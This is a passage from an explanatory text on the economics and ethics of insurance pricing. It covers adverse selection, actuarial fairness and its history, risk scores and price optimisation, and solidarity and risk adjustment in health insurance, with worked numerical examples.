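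The result depends on how strongly people respond to price. As there is no loading, total premiums must equal the losses insured. When the price of cover doubles for lower-risk people, a quarter of them stop buying, but the group's total premiums still rise from four losses' worth to six. Higher-risk people's premiums fall from four losses' worth to three, so the total rises from eight to nine. If lower-risk people were more sensitive to price, and only 100 of them stayed along with 120 higher-risk people, the single price would have to be about 2.6% and loss coverage would drop to 36%. Thomas and colleagues showed that, for a simple type of demand that is equally sensitive to price in both groups, pooling raises loss coverage when a 1% price increase cuts purchases by less than 1%.

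At Harvard, a 1% increase in a plan's premium cut its enrolment by about 2%, but those employees could switch to another plan. Thomas's argument concerns whether people buy any cover, and demand for that is often less sensitive to price. The argument fails in the five-person pool, where everyone would buy at a price matching their own risk, so pooling cuts loss coverage from 100% to 60%. Loss coverage also leaves out what insurance is worth to the 100 lower-risk people who gave it up. Economists who measure welfare by what people would pay would count their going without it as a loss.

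### When some insurers know more than others

Customers usually know more about their own risk than insurers do, but risk scores can reverse this. A driver may not know that their braking pattern predicts a crash, while an insurer with a good model does. The insurer can then pick out the safe drivers and leave the rest to its competitors.

Suppose two drivers have expected losses of $200 and $600, and a weak insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $400. A better-informed rival offers the safe driver a policy for $390. The weak insurer keeps only the riskier driver and loses $200. If it raises its price to $600 to break even, the rival can charge the safe driver $590. The safe driver then gets almost no benefit from the rival's knowledge, because no other insurer can tell that they are safe. If both insurers could tell the drivers apart, competition would bring their prices to $200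 and $600.

Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Competing under Information Heterogeneity*, studied this kind of competition in Italy, where drivers must have liability insurance and insurers may not refuse them. They tested whether some insurers know more than others, not whether insurers know more than drivers. Italy's public accident rating puts about 80% of policyholders in the best class, so it does little to distinguish drivers by risk, and insurers have good reason to build their own scores. The data covered 124,428 policies sold to new customers in the province of Rome from 2013 to 2021. Because the data followed drivers who changed company, Cosconati and colleagues could estimate each driver's underlying risk from later claims and see how closely each insurer's prices had matched it.

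A study of 11 insurers estimated that the random error in the two least precise firms' risk ratings was at least 50% larger than in the most precise firm's. Less precise insurers tended to end up with riskier customers (the correlation across the 11 firms was 0.78), but they survived partly because each customer cost them less to serve.

Cosconati and colleagues simulated a central bureau that combined all insurers' risk estimates and shared the result with them. Average premiums fell by 21.6%, because safe drivers got competing offers, and drivers' overall benefit rose by 15.7%. The gains went to lower-risk drivers, while higher-risk drivers' benefit fell by a third. In another simulation, a privacy rule left all insurers with ratings as imprecise as the worst in the market. Premiums fell by only 4.2%, but higher-risk drivers gained and lower-risk drivers lost very little. Both simulations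 model one-off competition for new customers. They leave out how insurers learn about drivers who stay, and whether insurers would still invest in better scores if they had to share them.

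## Actuarial fairness

When Cosconati and colleagues simulated a bureau that shared every insurer's risk estimates, safe drivers gained and risky drivers lost. Many people in insurance would call that fair. Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person's premium should match their expected loss. It is the main moral defence of risk scores, and it assumes that each person has a single expected loss.

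The economist Kenneth Arrow used the term more narrowly in a 1963 article on medical care. An actuarially fair premium equals the average cost of the claims it covers, so an insurer that charges it breaks even over many customers. The premium is fair in the same sense as a fair bet. Arrow showed that anyone who dislikes risk will prefer paying $200 for certain to a 5% chance of losing $4,000, and will also accept an "actuarially unfair" premium if it is not too unfair. The $300 premium in the earlier driver example is unfair in this sense because $100 of it is loading, but the insurer has not wronged anybody.

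People now use the phrase for three different claims:

- An insurer's premiums should cover its costs.
- People with equal risks should pay equal prices.
- It is just for each person to pay for their own risk.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 drivers, the insurer collects the same total from one price for everyone as from separate prices for the two risk groups, so both schemes cover its costs. Both also charge equal risks equally, since everyone pays the same under the single price. Only the claim about justice gives a moral reason to prefer two prices. Competition may push the insurer to charge two prices, but that doesn't make them just.

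A survey from the late 1980s found that 86% of US commercial health insurers screened applicants for HIV. Karen Clifford and Russel Iuculano defended testing in 1987 on the ground that insurers had a responsibility to charge each policyholder according to risk. In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (1990), the philosopher Norman Daniels replied that a premium can be accurate without being fair, and that showing an accurate premium is fair takes a separate moral argument. Insurers had a good reason to skip that argument, because if justice required them to turn away people with HIV, they didn't have to defend a system that left 37 million Americans without health insurance.

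### Where the idea came from

Heras, Pradier and Teira, in *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, trace the link between fairness and averages to Aristotle, who held that when two people with equal claims have unequal shares of a good, the fair share for each is the midpoint between them. In the sixteenth century, the theologian Domingo de Soto argued that business partners who took unequal risks should divide the proceeds in proportion to those risks. This reasoning also cleared insurers of usury, because an insurer could lose money on the contract, whereas a lender could demand repayment whatever happened. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens calculated that a gambler with equal chances of winning a or b holds a position worth (a + b)/2, so that is the fair price for taking the gambler's place.

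The chances in insurance could not be calculated as they could for dice, and people disagreed about where they should come from. The French jurist Jean Domat considered a contract about an uncertain event fair if both sides were equally ignorant of the outcome. For example, friends without children might set up a fund to pay the dowries of any daughters they had later. A friend who went on to have only sons would have no grounds for complaint, because nobody had known who would have daughters. The astronomer Edmund Halley took the chances from records of deaths in the city of Breslau. In 1693 he put the odds of surviving the next year at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50, and argued that the price of insurance should be based on these odds.

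A dispute over a widows' pension fund in Hanover involved both of these ideas of fairness. The fund opened in 1767, set its prices from a mortality table and recruited more than 5,000 couples in about ten years. In the early 1780s many subscribers stopped paying and complained that they had been cheated by bad arithmetic. Lawyers from the University of Leipzig answered, much as Domat would have, that the contract depended on the length of human life, which was uncertain for everybody.

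The mortality tables of the time also disagreed, so even better arithmetic could not have produced one fair price. Depending on the table, a person of 20 could expect to live another 19 years or another 40, and the price of an annuity at that age varied by up to 60%. Heras and colleagues conjecture that the idea of a single objective price survived because nineteenth-century insurers found it useful for attracting healthy customers. British companies did not adopt common tables until the 1880s. Those tables described certain healthy white men, and the companies charged everyone else extra.

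### Paying for risks nobody chose

The moral argument for charging people according to their scores needs three premises:

1. People should bear the cost of the risk they bring to a pool.
2. A risk score measures that risk.
3. The risk belongs to the person and does not depend on what the insurer does.

Daniels criticised the idea that people should bear the cost of their own risk because he thought it rested on a very strong assumption, that people are entitled to profit from any of their traits, including good health. Robert Nozick's libertarian philosophy offers one defence, since it treats making a healthy person subsidise a sick one as taking property without consent. David Gauthier's theory offers another, that if justice is a bargain between rational people, the healthy will only accept terms that preserve their advantage.

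Daniels objected that such a bargain carries forward inequalities that nobody has justified. He also pointed out that Americans already reject the assumption in its general form, because the law forbids employers from rewarding people for their race or sex even where the market would. He conceded that this controversy does not refute the assumption, but insurers who rely on it then need to defend it.

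Many philosophers hold that inequalities are acceptable if they come from people's choices and unfair if they come from luck. Nobody chooses their age or genes, so this view seems to rule out much of insurance pricing. Pantin (2025) defends risk-based prices in *Premium Justice* and shows that a blanket ban on pricing by unchosen traits could fail to achieve its aim. Pantin imagines poor families in modest houses beside a fire-prone wilderness and rich families who inherited mansions in a safe area.

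Suppose a poor family's $200,000 house has a 1% chance of burning down each year, and a $1.5 million mansion has a 0.1% chance. If an insurer covers one of each and charges only enough to cover expected losses, each premium depends on what the insurer is allowed to consider.

| What the insurer may use | Poor family's premium | Rich family's premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fire risk and house value | $2,000 | $1,500 |
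| House value only | $412 | $3,088 |
| Fire risk only | $3,182 | $318 |
| Neither | $1,750 | $1,750 |

Banning both factors saves the poor family only $250, and banning just the wrong one costs them more than $1,000. This is a good reason to choose carefully which factors to ban, but it doesn't show that the poor family deserves to pay $2,000.

Pantin's positive argument is that people who insure together should split the gain evenly, since none of them could pool their risk alone. In one example, Charles, who has a genetic disease, expects medical bills of $5,000 and would pay up to $6,250 for cover. David expects $3,500 and would pay up to $4,375. If both pay $4,250, Charles gets cover for $2,000 less than it is worth to him, and David for only $125 less. If each pays his own expected cost, their gains are $1,250 and $875, which is much closer to equal.

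The calculation takes Charles's illness as given and divides only the benefit that insurance adds. Charles has $1,500 less than David to spend on everything else under the supposedly more equal arrangement, but the same amount under the single price. Pantin accepts that people like Charles may deserve help but thinks it should come from taxes. Pantin also thinks the case against risk-based prices is strong where insurance regulation is the only politically possible way to pay for basic needs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a government will pay for that help.

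A separate objection is that some prices demean people. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it treats people as having lower moral worth, so charging by race would be wrong even if it predicted claims perfectly. Charging more on a flood plain doesn't demean anyone, so this objection rules out certain factors but not most risk-based pricing. In *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, Heath (2007) reached a similar position, defending a limited right to price by risk, with exceptions where other important social goods are at stake. Heath rejected the main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust, but found that the usual defences of them would give insurers far more freedom than most businesses have.

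Insurers can also appeal to freedom of contract. Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, revive Domat's idea and argue that any price is fair if both sides accept it while equally uncertain about the loss. They test this on the case of Ed Stein, an American who joined a private Medicare Advantage plan at 65, when he was healthy. Seven years later he had severe cancer, and his plan had no good local specialist. He could no longer get an affordable Medigap policy to go with traditional Medicare, because insurers must accept all applicants only in the six months after they turn 65. Heras and colleagues consider this fair unless somebody misled Stein when he joined, since neither he nor the insurer knew he would fall ill.

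An insurer and a customer are less likely to be equally uncertain when the insurer holds a score that the customer has never seen. Heras and colleagues reply that regulators correct this imbalance by deciding which factors insurers may use. If so, the fairness of the price depends on how well regulators choose those factors.

### One driver, several averages

The claim that a score measures a person's risk faces what philosophers call the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and those groups have different average risks. Suppose a pool of 1,000 drivers contains 250 of each of the following kinds.

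| Chance of a claim | New car | Old car | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives by day | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Drives at night | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Average for both | 4% | 6% | 5% |

One insurer sorts drivers by when they drive and another by the age of their car. Someone who drives a new car at night scores 7% with the first company and 4% with the second. With the claim size and expenses assumed earlier, the premiums are $407 and $247. Both scores are accurate in the sense that the drivers each company gives that score make claims at that rate. An insurer that used both facts would score this driver at 6% and charge $353, and adding a third fact would probably change the price again.

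More data improves the estimate only up to a point. The insurer would expect 15 claims a year from the 250 night drivers with new cars, but by chance it could easily see 11 or 19, and claims from smaller groups vary even more relative to their size. If an insurer could predict perfectly, it would know which drivers were going to crash, and there would be no risk left to insure. Arrow made a similar point about people who are already chronically ill, for whom he thought insurance in the strict sense was probably pointless. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, also questioned how anyone could assign a group's risk to a single person.

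Many US car insurers use credit-based insurance scores, which are calculated from a person's record of borrowing and repaying. These scores predict claims very well, but nobody has a clear account of why. Careful people might pay their bills and also drive safely. Or people short of money might claim for a dent that a richer driver would pay to fix, in which case the score predicts the insurer's costs without measuring how safely people drive.

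The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony from debates over these scores. According to The Society Pages, she found that policymakers objected when the scores penalised people who, in their view, had done nothing wrong, and not because the scores were mysterious. They tried to add exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. Such an exception protects a widow who fell behind on her bills, even if her score predicts her claims correctly, but not someone who overspent.

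The public may also object to insurers using a factor that plausibly causes losses. Heras and colleagues cite another study by Kiviat, in which only 30% of Americans thought it legitimate for car insurers to consider how much people drive at night. Night driving affects the risk of a crash, but many people drive at night because of their jobs. Kiviat's findings suggest that much of the opposition to scores is about who deserves to pay, so a more accurate score would not end it.

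Some regulators have become less sure of their objections. Huang's *When algorithms set your premium* reports on a June 2026 workshop where Philip Barlow, of the District of Columbia's insurance department, said his office had wanted to ban credit scores but became conflicted after seeing claims data that matched the premiums. Barlow thought insurers could explain the "statistical why" of their models but not always the "rational why".

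A credit score may also partly stand in for race. Huang describes research that tested 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, the use of a neutral factor as a substitute for a protected trait. The standard audit method flagged none, but a corrected method flagged all 34, with 16 above the threshold for a substantial effect. The test covered insurers' prices as a whole, so it doesn't show how much credit scores contributed.

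### Two prices that both match the cost

Arrow wrote that insurance ideally covers events "out of the control of the individual", and he worried that insured people would become careless. He did not consider that the insurer's own price might change the risk.

In the earlier example, two drivers were equally risky until a surcharge made one neglect the car and the other slow down. Charging them $633 and $505 would match each driver's cost exactly, although those costs differ only because of how the drivers reacted to the insurer's prices.

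The same driver can have two premiums that each equal the expected cost of their claims. Suppose a driver with worn tyres will replace them only if the premium is below $400. The chance of a claim is 5% on new tyres and 9% on worn ones.

| Premium charged | What the driver does | Expected loss | Premium that matches this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Replaces the tyres | $200 | $300 |
| $513 | Keeps the worn tyres | $360 | $513 |

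Both premiums are actuarially fair. If the insurer begins with a score of 9%, the claims will match it every year, and a rival that looks at the same claims will also quote $513. The driver pays $213 more than at the lower premium and is more likely to crash. The insurer, which keeps 5% of each premium as profit, makes about $11 more.

A defender could answer that the driver chose to keep the worn tyres. That is a good answer if the driver could afford new ones at either premium, but not if the premium used up the money for them. In that case, the driver's risk depends on the premium charged, and an actuary's data cannot show which risk the driver ought to pay for. The $300 premium seems better because it prevents crashes and saves the driver money, not because it is more accurate.

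Interventions create the same difficulty. Suppose an insurer flags houses for a plumber's visit, which costs $100, and a leak in one of them costs $10,000. Without a visit, each flagged house has a 4% chance of a leak each year, which costs the insurer $400 on average. A visit cuts the chance to 1%, so the average cost falls to $200, including the visit. If the insurer charges the owner for the 4% risk and sends nobody, half the charge covers a cost the insurer could have avoided. The owner could hire a plumber, but might not know that the insurer had flagged the house.

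How much this matters depends on how strongly people react, and nobody has measured whether surcharges make drivers more dangerous. When people can't change a risk factor, such as their age, the risk is much the same at any price and belongs to the person. But nobody chooses their age, so it is hard to argue that they deserve to pay for it. It is easier to hold people responsible for risks they can control, but those risks are the most likely to change with the price. The argument that people deserve their premiums works best for a risk that somebody chose freely and can't easily undo, such as the fire risk to a house that a wealthy owner built on a hillside known to burn.

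### When prices reduce losses

A defender of risk-based prices can drop the claim about what people deserve and argue from the prices' effects. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, give two reasons for letting insurers sort people by risk, one of which is to encourage people to reduce their risk. If a price lowers risk by making people more careful, that counts in its favour. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the drivers who made fewer claims while a device recorded them.

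Premiums that are too low can also lead people to take more risk. Suppose a new house would have an expected fire loss of $6,000 a year on a dry hillside and $500 in town. If the insurer charges $1,500 on the hillside and $500 in town, a buyer who values the view at $2,000 a year will build on the hillside, because the extra premium is only $1,000. Expected losses then rise by $5,500 a year for a view worth $2,000. If premiums matched expected losses, the buyer would build in town. At the June workshop, Benjamin Keys of the Wharton School made the same case for risk-based prices, which steer building away from dangerous places, but said that poorer communities would need help from explicit policies.

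The incentive argument works well for decisions that people have yet to make and can afford to make differently. It is much weaker for a family that bought a house on a fire-prone hillside 30 years ago and can't sell. A high premium might persuade them to clear the brush, but it can't change the house's location. An insurer could keep most of that incentive by giving a discount for cleared brush and spreading the rest of the cost more widely. The argument therefore supports charging people for the part of the risk they can change, which is often a small part of their risk score.

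The reply is also an argument against some prices that match costs exactly. For the driver with worn tyres, a price of $300 leads to fewer crashes than $513. An insurer that defends its prices by their results needs evidence of how customers respond to them, which accurate scores do not provide.

### Charging people who are unlikely to leave

Price optimisation, in the sense regulators object to, means setting premiums partly by how much a customer will pay before looking for another insurer. Suppose two customers each have an expected loss of $200 and a cost-based premium of $300. One compares quotes every year. The other hasn't done so for a decade, and a model predicts that this customer will stay if the premium rises to $360. The extra $60 covers no expected loss or expense. If anything, the loyal customer should pay less, because the insurer doesn't have to spend money finding a replacement.

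This practice violates actuarial fairness because it breaks the rule that equal risks should pay equal prices. In a 2015 bulletin, Vermont's regulator objected that two policyholders with the same loss history and risk could get different premium increases (Insurance Journal, 2015). Vermont law treats price differences as unfair if they don't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. Maryland became the first state to declare the practice illegal in 2014, and Virginia was the 19th US jurisdiction to warn insurers about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016). A task force of state regulators listed factors that insurers should not use to set prices, including a customer's tendency to shop around, ask questions or file complaints (quoted in Consumer Reports, 2020).

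In October 2026, West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, also warned in a bulletin that some home and car insurers "may be using" price optimisation in the state. State law prohibits rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory" (West Virginia Legislature, *West Virginia Code §33-20*). *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, replied that no US home or car insurer uses price optimisation, and that State Farm denied using it. Hunter has not said what prompted the bulletin.

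Some defences of risk-based pricing would also permit price optimisation. If a price is fair whenever both sides accept it while equally uncertain about the loss, then $360 is fair as long as nobody misled the customer. Landes raised this problem by asking whether a price would still be fair if it reflected how much the customer disliked risk. Pantin's principle of dividing the gains equally would even permit an insurer to charge every customer the most they would pay, because all customers would then have the same gain of zero. Pantin answers that competition normally prevents such prices and that its benefits are worth protecting. But competition gives little protection to customers who never compare prices.

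An insurer could also charge two groups the same price while treating one of them worse. Suppose both pay $300, but one has an expected loss of $160 and the other $200. The lower-risk group then pays $140 above its expected loss, compared with $100 for the other group. A regulator who compared only the premiums would miss this difference. Huang points out that it can arise when a lower-risk group is less likely to shop around.

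Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) predicts that better data and AI will spread price optimisation in most industries unless laws prevent it. An insurer might not need a separate model of loyalty to optimise prices, because a pricing model trained to maximise profit at renewal can use an input as ordinary as the number of years with the company to identify customers who would tolerate an increase. A model trained to predict claims is unlikely to learn who they are.

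## Solidarity

Solidarity is the principle that members of an insurance pool share costs instead of each paying for their own expected losses, as they would under actuarial fairness. Legislators apply it most widely to health insurance. An insurer that can't charge sick people more still has a reason to identify them, so risk scores remain relevant.

### Sharing luck, risk and income

In the earlier pool of 1,000 drivers, about 50 had an accident, and the premiums of the other 950 helped pay for those accidents. All insurance spreads the cost of bad luck in this way, even when each price matches the buyer's risk exactly. Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko call this chance solidarity. They distinguish it from risk solidarity, in which lower-risk people subsidise higher-risk people, and from income solidarity, in which richer people also pay more. In *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity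 and Individual Responsibility?*, Cevolini and Esposito (2025) use the same classification and point out that chance solidarity doesn't require fellow feeling, since policyholders don't know each other.

Suppose an engineer earns $80,000 and expects $2,000 of medical costs, while a cleaner with diabetes earns $20,000 and expects $8,000.

| What they share | Typical legal form | Engineer pays | Cleaner pays |
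|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | A private contract priced by risk | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Luck and risk | Community rating | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Luck, risk and income | A contribution of 10% of earnings | $8,000 | $2,000 |

Community rating means that an insurer charges everyone in an area the same price for the same cover. It rarely works alone. An insurer that couldn't charge the cleaner more might refuse to cover them, so legislators usually also require insurers to accept every applicant. Many countries make membership compulsory because the engineer might otherwise leave. Germany's public sickness funds also redistribute income, because they charge a percentage of wages up to a ceiling.

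The Affordable Care Act's limits on premiums are a looser form of community rating. *Social Solidarity in Health Care, American-Style* (Fuse Brown, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) describes the Act as a significant shift in American philosophy from actuarial fairness towards solidarity.

### Misfortune and mutual aid

One argument for sharing risk is that the cleaner didn't choose to have diabetes, and a higher premium would add to that misfortune. Philosophers who want to compensate people for bad luck, such as Ronald Dworkin, conclude that people with high medical needs should be able to buy cover on much the same terms as everyone else. But this argument only applies to risks people didn't choose. Anyone applying it strictly would have to decide how much of a smoker's heart disease came from smoking and how much was inherited.

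Jost (2012), in *A Mutual Aid Society?*, recalls that the political scientist Deborah Stone's best-known article, from 1993, called mutual aid "the essence of community" and contrasted it with each person paying for their own risk. Stone (2008), in *Protect the Sick*, explains that under mutual aid a community decides in advance which needs deserve help and then meets them for all its members. She argues that medical care qualifies because people need good health to learn and work, and because most illness is outside their control. Stone would leave unhealthy habits to education and regulation, and have insurance pay for the care people need "regardless of why they need it".

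Stone argues that competition undid a partial system of mutual aid in the United States. From the 1930s to the early 1980s, the non-profit Blue Cross Blue Shield companies charged all large employers in a community the same rate and asked nothing about their workers' health. Around 1980, commercial insurers began to offer lower prices to employers whose workers had cost less in the past, a practice called experience rating. Suppose one firm's workers cost $3,000 each and another's cost $5,000, and both firms pay a community rate of $4,000 per worker. If the healthier firm accepts a rival's offer of $3,200, the community rate for the other firm must rise to $5,000.

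Insurers can also shift costs to sick people without predicting anything. Only people who use care pay deductibles and prescription charges, so Stone considers these a more precise way of charging the sick than any actuarial calculation. Stone cites a comparison in which American dialysis patients paid an average of $114 a month for related drugs, while British patients paid less than $8. Because of cost, 29% of the American patients sometimes went without the drugs, compared with under 6% of the British patients. A law that bans risk-based premiums but allows large deductibles still leaves sick people paying much of the cost of their illness.

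This history is good evidence that voluntary community rating can't survive competitors who price by risk, but weaker evidence that Americans had agreed to look after each other, since an employer could buy from Blue Cross without thinking about its neighbours. Stone also argued, in an essay for The American Prospect, that insurers' advertisements taught the public that people are not responsible for each other. Someone who believes that has no reason to accept the argument from mutual aid.

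### Agreeing before anyone knows

The argument from prudence does not depend on sympathy for others. Suppose two friends have $30,000 each. One of them has a condition that will cost $20,000 to treat, but neither knows which. If they agree today to split the bill, each will pay $10,000. If a test shows who has the condition before they agree, the healthy friend has no financial reason to split it.

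| | Healthy friend keeps | Ill friend keeps | Value to each beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, then learn | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| They learn first | $30,000 | $10,000 | about $17,320 |

The last column gives the certain sum each friend would consider as good as the gamble. The calculation assumes that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their money, a common way to represent dislike of risk, so the sum is √($30,000 × $10,000). Early news costs each friend the equivalent of $2,680, although it causes no illness and does not raise the bill. They would pay up to that much to keep the test result sealed until they had signed.

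The economist Jack Hirshleifer proved that information can stop people from sharing risk if it arrives before they trade, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), he imagined people who hold claims to corn that pay out under different future conditions, such as good or bad weather. If someone announces the future conditions before they can trade, people whose claims won't pay out can no longer sell them. Hirshleifer concluded that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over. The news would do no harm if they had already traded.

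Hirshleifer added that the conclusion may change if people can use the information. Suppose an early test lets the ill friend have a treatment that costs $12,000 instead of $20,000. Learning first now leaves the friends with $30,000 and $18,000, which is worth about $23,240 to each beforehand and is better than splitting the cost of late treatment. In this example, early news is worth having even without insurance if it brings the cost below about $16,700. *The Two Faces of Information*, an economics working paper, combines both effects in one model and shows when even free and accurate public information leaves people worse off.

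The friends do best if they sign first and test afterwards. Each then pays $6,000 and keeps $24,000. A rule that stops insurers from pricing by health has much the same effect, because people can find out about their health and act on it without losing their cover.

Bad news about a person's health arrives gradually, through a blood test, a heart attack or a new risk score. Reclassification risk is the risk that new information about a person will raise their future premium or end their cover. A one-year health policy pays for this year's illness but doesn't protect the patient from a higher price next year, whereas a whole-life insurance policy protects against later price rises. Private health insurers could sell similar long contracts, but customers who stayed healthy would be tempted to leave for a cheaper policy, and the insurer would then struggle to keep its promise to the rest. Compulsory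 membership keeps healthy people in an arrangement that they would have wanted earlier.

Prudence cannot justify cover for everyone, however, because a child born with a serious genetic disease could never have insured against it while the outcome was uncertain. Defenders answer that we should imagine what people would choose before birth. But nobody made that choice, so the argument depends on the moral view that luck at birth should not decide what people pay, which is the same as the argument from misfortune.

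### What pricing by health would cost

A ban on pricing by health protects people from reclassification risk but encourages adverse selection. *Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (Handel, Hendel and Whinston, 2015) estimates both effects. It uses the medical claims and plan choices of employees at a large American firm to work out how much risk each household faced and how much it disliked risk. It then simulates a market in which everyone has to buy a plan covering either 90% or 60% of their medical costs.

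Under pure community rating, the market for the 90% plan collapsed and everybody ended up in the 60% plan. A person with a steady income would have paid $619 a year to be able to buy the 90% plan at the average cost of covering everyone.

Handel and colleagues then let insurers set four prices, one for each quarter of the population ranked by health. More people bought the generous plan, but a typical 25-year-old who didn't know how their health would develop would have paid $3,082 a year until 65 to avoid this pricing. That is five times the loss from adverse selection, and about half of average medical spending. When insurers could also price by age, the healthiest quarter of people aged 25 to 30 paid $126 a year for the 60% plan and the sickest quarter paid $5,520.

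The loss grew with the number of health groups. In a version with 90% and 80% plans, the 25-year-old's loss compared with the original community-rated market was $3,265 a year with four groups, $5,585 with ten and $11,895 with fifty. This matters for machine learning because a better risk score lets an insurer sort people into more groups.

When Handel and colleagues let people save and borrow freely in a slightly simpler model, the loss from health-based pricing fell from $3,352 to $1,540 a year, and the loss from adverse selection fell from $765 to $269. Managers whose pay rose steeply could prefer health-based pricing, because it charged them less when they were young and earned less. That advantage disappeared once insurers could price by age, as they are allowed to do in the United States.

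The results come from people with stable jobs at one firm, and the model assumes that everybody buys insurance. If healthy people could go without it, adverse selection would probably cost more. The model also assumes that medical spending doesn't depend on the plan and that prices don't affect how people's health develops. It leaves out the deaths that follow when sick people lose cover, as well as any healthier living that risk-based prices might encourage. The five-to-one ratio is not a forecast for a national market, but moderate errors in the estimates wouldn't reverse a gap that large.

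### Objections to pooling

Pooling weakens the reward for prevention. Suppose a person could spend $60 on something that cuts their expected losses by $100. If premiums match risk, their premium falls by $100 and they gain $40. In a community-rated pool of 1,000 people, their premium falls by ten cents. *That's Not Fair*, a study of an insurer created by statute, raises the concern that people with subsidised premiums will rely on their cover instead of reducing the danger.

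The objection is fairly weak in health insurance. People already have good reasons to avoid a heart attack, and the randomised trials of wellness programmes found that rewards did little for employees' health. The objection is much stronger for the earlier buyer who was choosing between a dry hillside and the town.

Low-risk people may also leave, as the five-person pool showed. The engineer who pays $5,000 for cover that costs $2,000 to provide has a reason to go. Subsidies or compulsory membership can prevent this, but anyone who thinks the engineer owes the cleaner nothing has a moral reason to object to compulsion. The argument from prudence provides the best reply to the engineer, because it shows that someone who wants to join when their health is uncertain and leave when the news is good wants protection without paying for it.

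Community rating can also move money from poor people to rich ones. If the engineer had diabetes and the cleaner were healthy, both would pay $5,000, and the cleaner would subsidise someone who earned four times as much. The economist John Goodman makes a similar complaint about the old Blue Cross system, in which a 60-year-old paid the same as a 25-year-old despite having about four times the medical costs. Some of these transfers even out, since most 25-year-olds reach 60, but young people usually earn less and some will die before they benefit. Charging by income removes the problem more directly. If each paid 10% of earnings, the healthy cleaner would pay $2,000 and the engineer with diabetes would pay $8,000.

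The case for solidarity is weaker outside health insurance. Stone accepts that it is fair for people to pay their own way for many things. Health insurance differs from other kinds. *The Law of Large Umbrellas*, a law review article, points out that American health insurers pay for check-ups and for illnesses people already have, which are poorly suited to traditional insurance. Governments use insurers to pay for care they could fund from taxes.

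Life insurance also differs because buyers choose the amount of cover. Suppose everyone pays $5 a year for each $1,000 of life cover. A person with advanced cancer and a 50% chance of dying within the year could buy $1 million of cover for $5,000, with an expected payout of $500,000. A patient can't exploit health insurance in the same way, because treatment is little use to people who don't need it. A government that wanted solidarity in life insurance could limit it to a modest sum, perhaps enough to pay off a small mortgage.

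Governments make motor insurance compulsory mainly to protect the people whom drivers injure. A high price that keeps a reckless driver off the road serves that purpose. A nurse who has to drive home at 3 a.m. has a better claim to have others share the cost, because society needs people to work at night.

### Prediction and mutual support

The sociologists Alberto Cevolini and Elena Esposito worry that better prediction will weaken solidarity even where no law changes. In *From pool to profile* (2020), they argued that shared uncertainty is a resource for insurers, because people join a pool when none of them knows who will need it. An insurer that could predict each person's losses might end up with "segments of one". People at low risk would refuse to pay for others, while those at high risk would face prices they couldn't afford.

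Cevolini and Esposito also argued that insurance has usually encouraged people to act, since someone with cover can start a business or take a journey despite the danger, but that behavioural prices could discourage people from acting at all. They noted that Progressive's telematics programme advised customers to "drive less overall". In one of their examples, a mother who collects her son from a nightclub so that he gets home safely might get a worse telematics score for driving at night. A baker who starts work before dawn would either get a poor score or miss the discount for being monitored. They called any such projection highly speculative at that stage.

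By 2025 Cevolini and Esposito had interviewed people at private insurers, public sickness funds and software firms, and their concern had moved from prediction to prevention. An insurer that coaches its customers makes differences in behaviour visible. Customers who exercise daily may begin to resent paying for those who don't, and blame may replace a sense of shared uncertainty. But Cevolini and Esposito found that insurers still set premiums mostly by traditional methods and used behavioural scores only to give rewards. One software supplier told them that insurers prefer to be "all carrot and no stick".

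Describing these discounts as rewards is partly misleading, because someone has to pay for them. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 drivers, each paying $300, offers $25 off to the 800 with good scores. If claims don't change, it must raise the standard price to $320 to collect the same total. The 800 then pay $295 and the other 200 pay $320, so the reward for one group works as a surcharge on the other. Stone makes the same complaint about wellness discounts for people with normal weight or blood pressure.

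The reply to Cevolini and Esposito is that prevention can give members of a pool a reason to help each other. They themselves note that avoidable losses raise everyone's future premiums. In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers, a single price would fall from $300 to $247 if the 200 riskier drivers became as safe as the other 800. But the safer drivers would gain nothing if the insurer were already charging them $247. Prevention therefore benefits the whole pool only to the extent that its members share a price.

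Cevolini and Esposito mostly interviewed companies. Surveying customers before and after they join a coaching programme would give better evidence of whether coaching makes people less willing to share risks.

### Paying insurers for sicker members

Community rating gives insurers a reason to avoid sick people. If every member pays $5,000, an insurer gains from a person who costs $2,000 and loses on one who costs $8,000. It can't refuse the sicker person, but it might leave cancer specialists out of its network or advertise in gyms. Risk adjustment reduces this incentive by compensating insurers for having sicker members.

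Under the formula for the Affordable Care Act, as Handel and colleagues present it, money moves between insurers:

payment per member = (plan's relative risk − plan's relative generosity) × average premium

Suppose the average premium is $5,000, half of the members are in a plan that covers 90% of costs, and the other half are in a plan that covers 60%. Average coverage is 75%, so the generous plan's relative generosity is 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. If its members cost 1.4 times the market average, it receives (1.4 − 1.2) × $5,000, or $1,000 per member, and the other plan pays the same amount. If its members had cost 1.2 times the average, it would have received nothing, because its higher costs would have come entirely from its better coverage.

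In the simulated market, these payments raised the share of buyers choosing the 90% plan from zero to 49%. A person with a steady income gained the equivalent of $349 a year. However, Handel and colleagues assumed that the regulator knew exactly how healthy everyone was.

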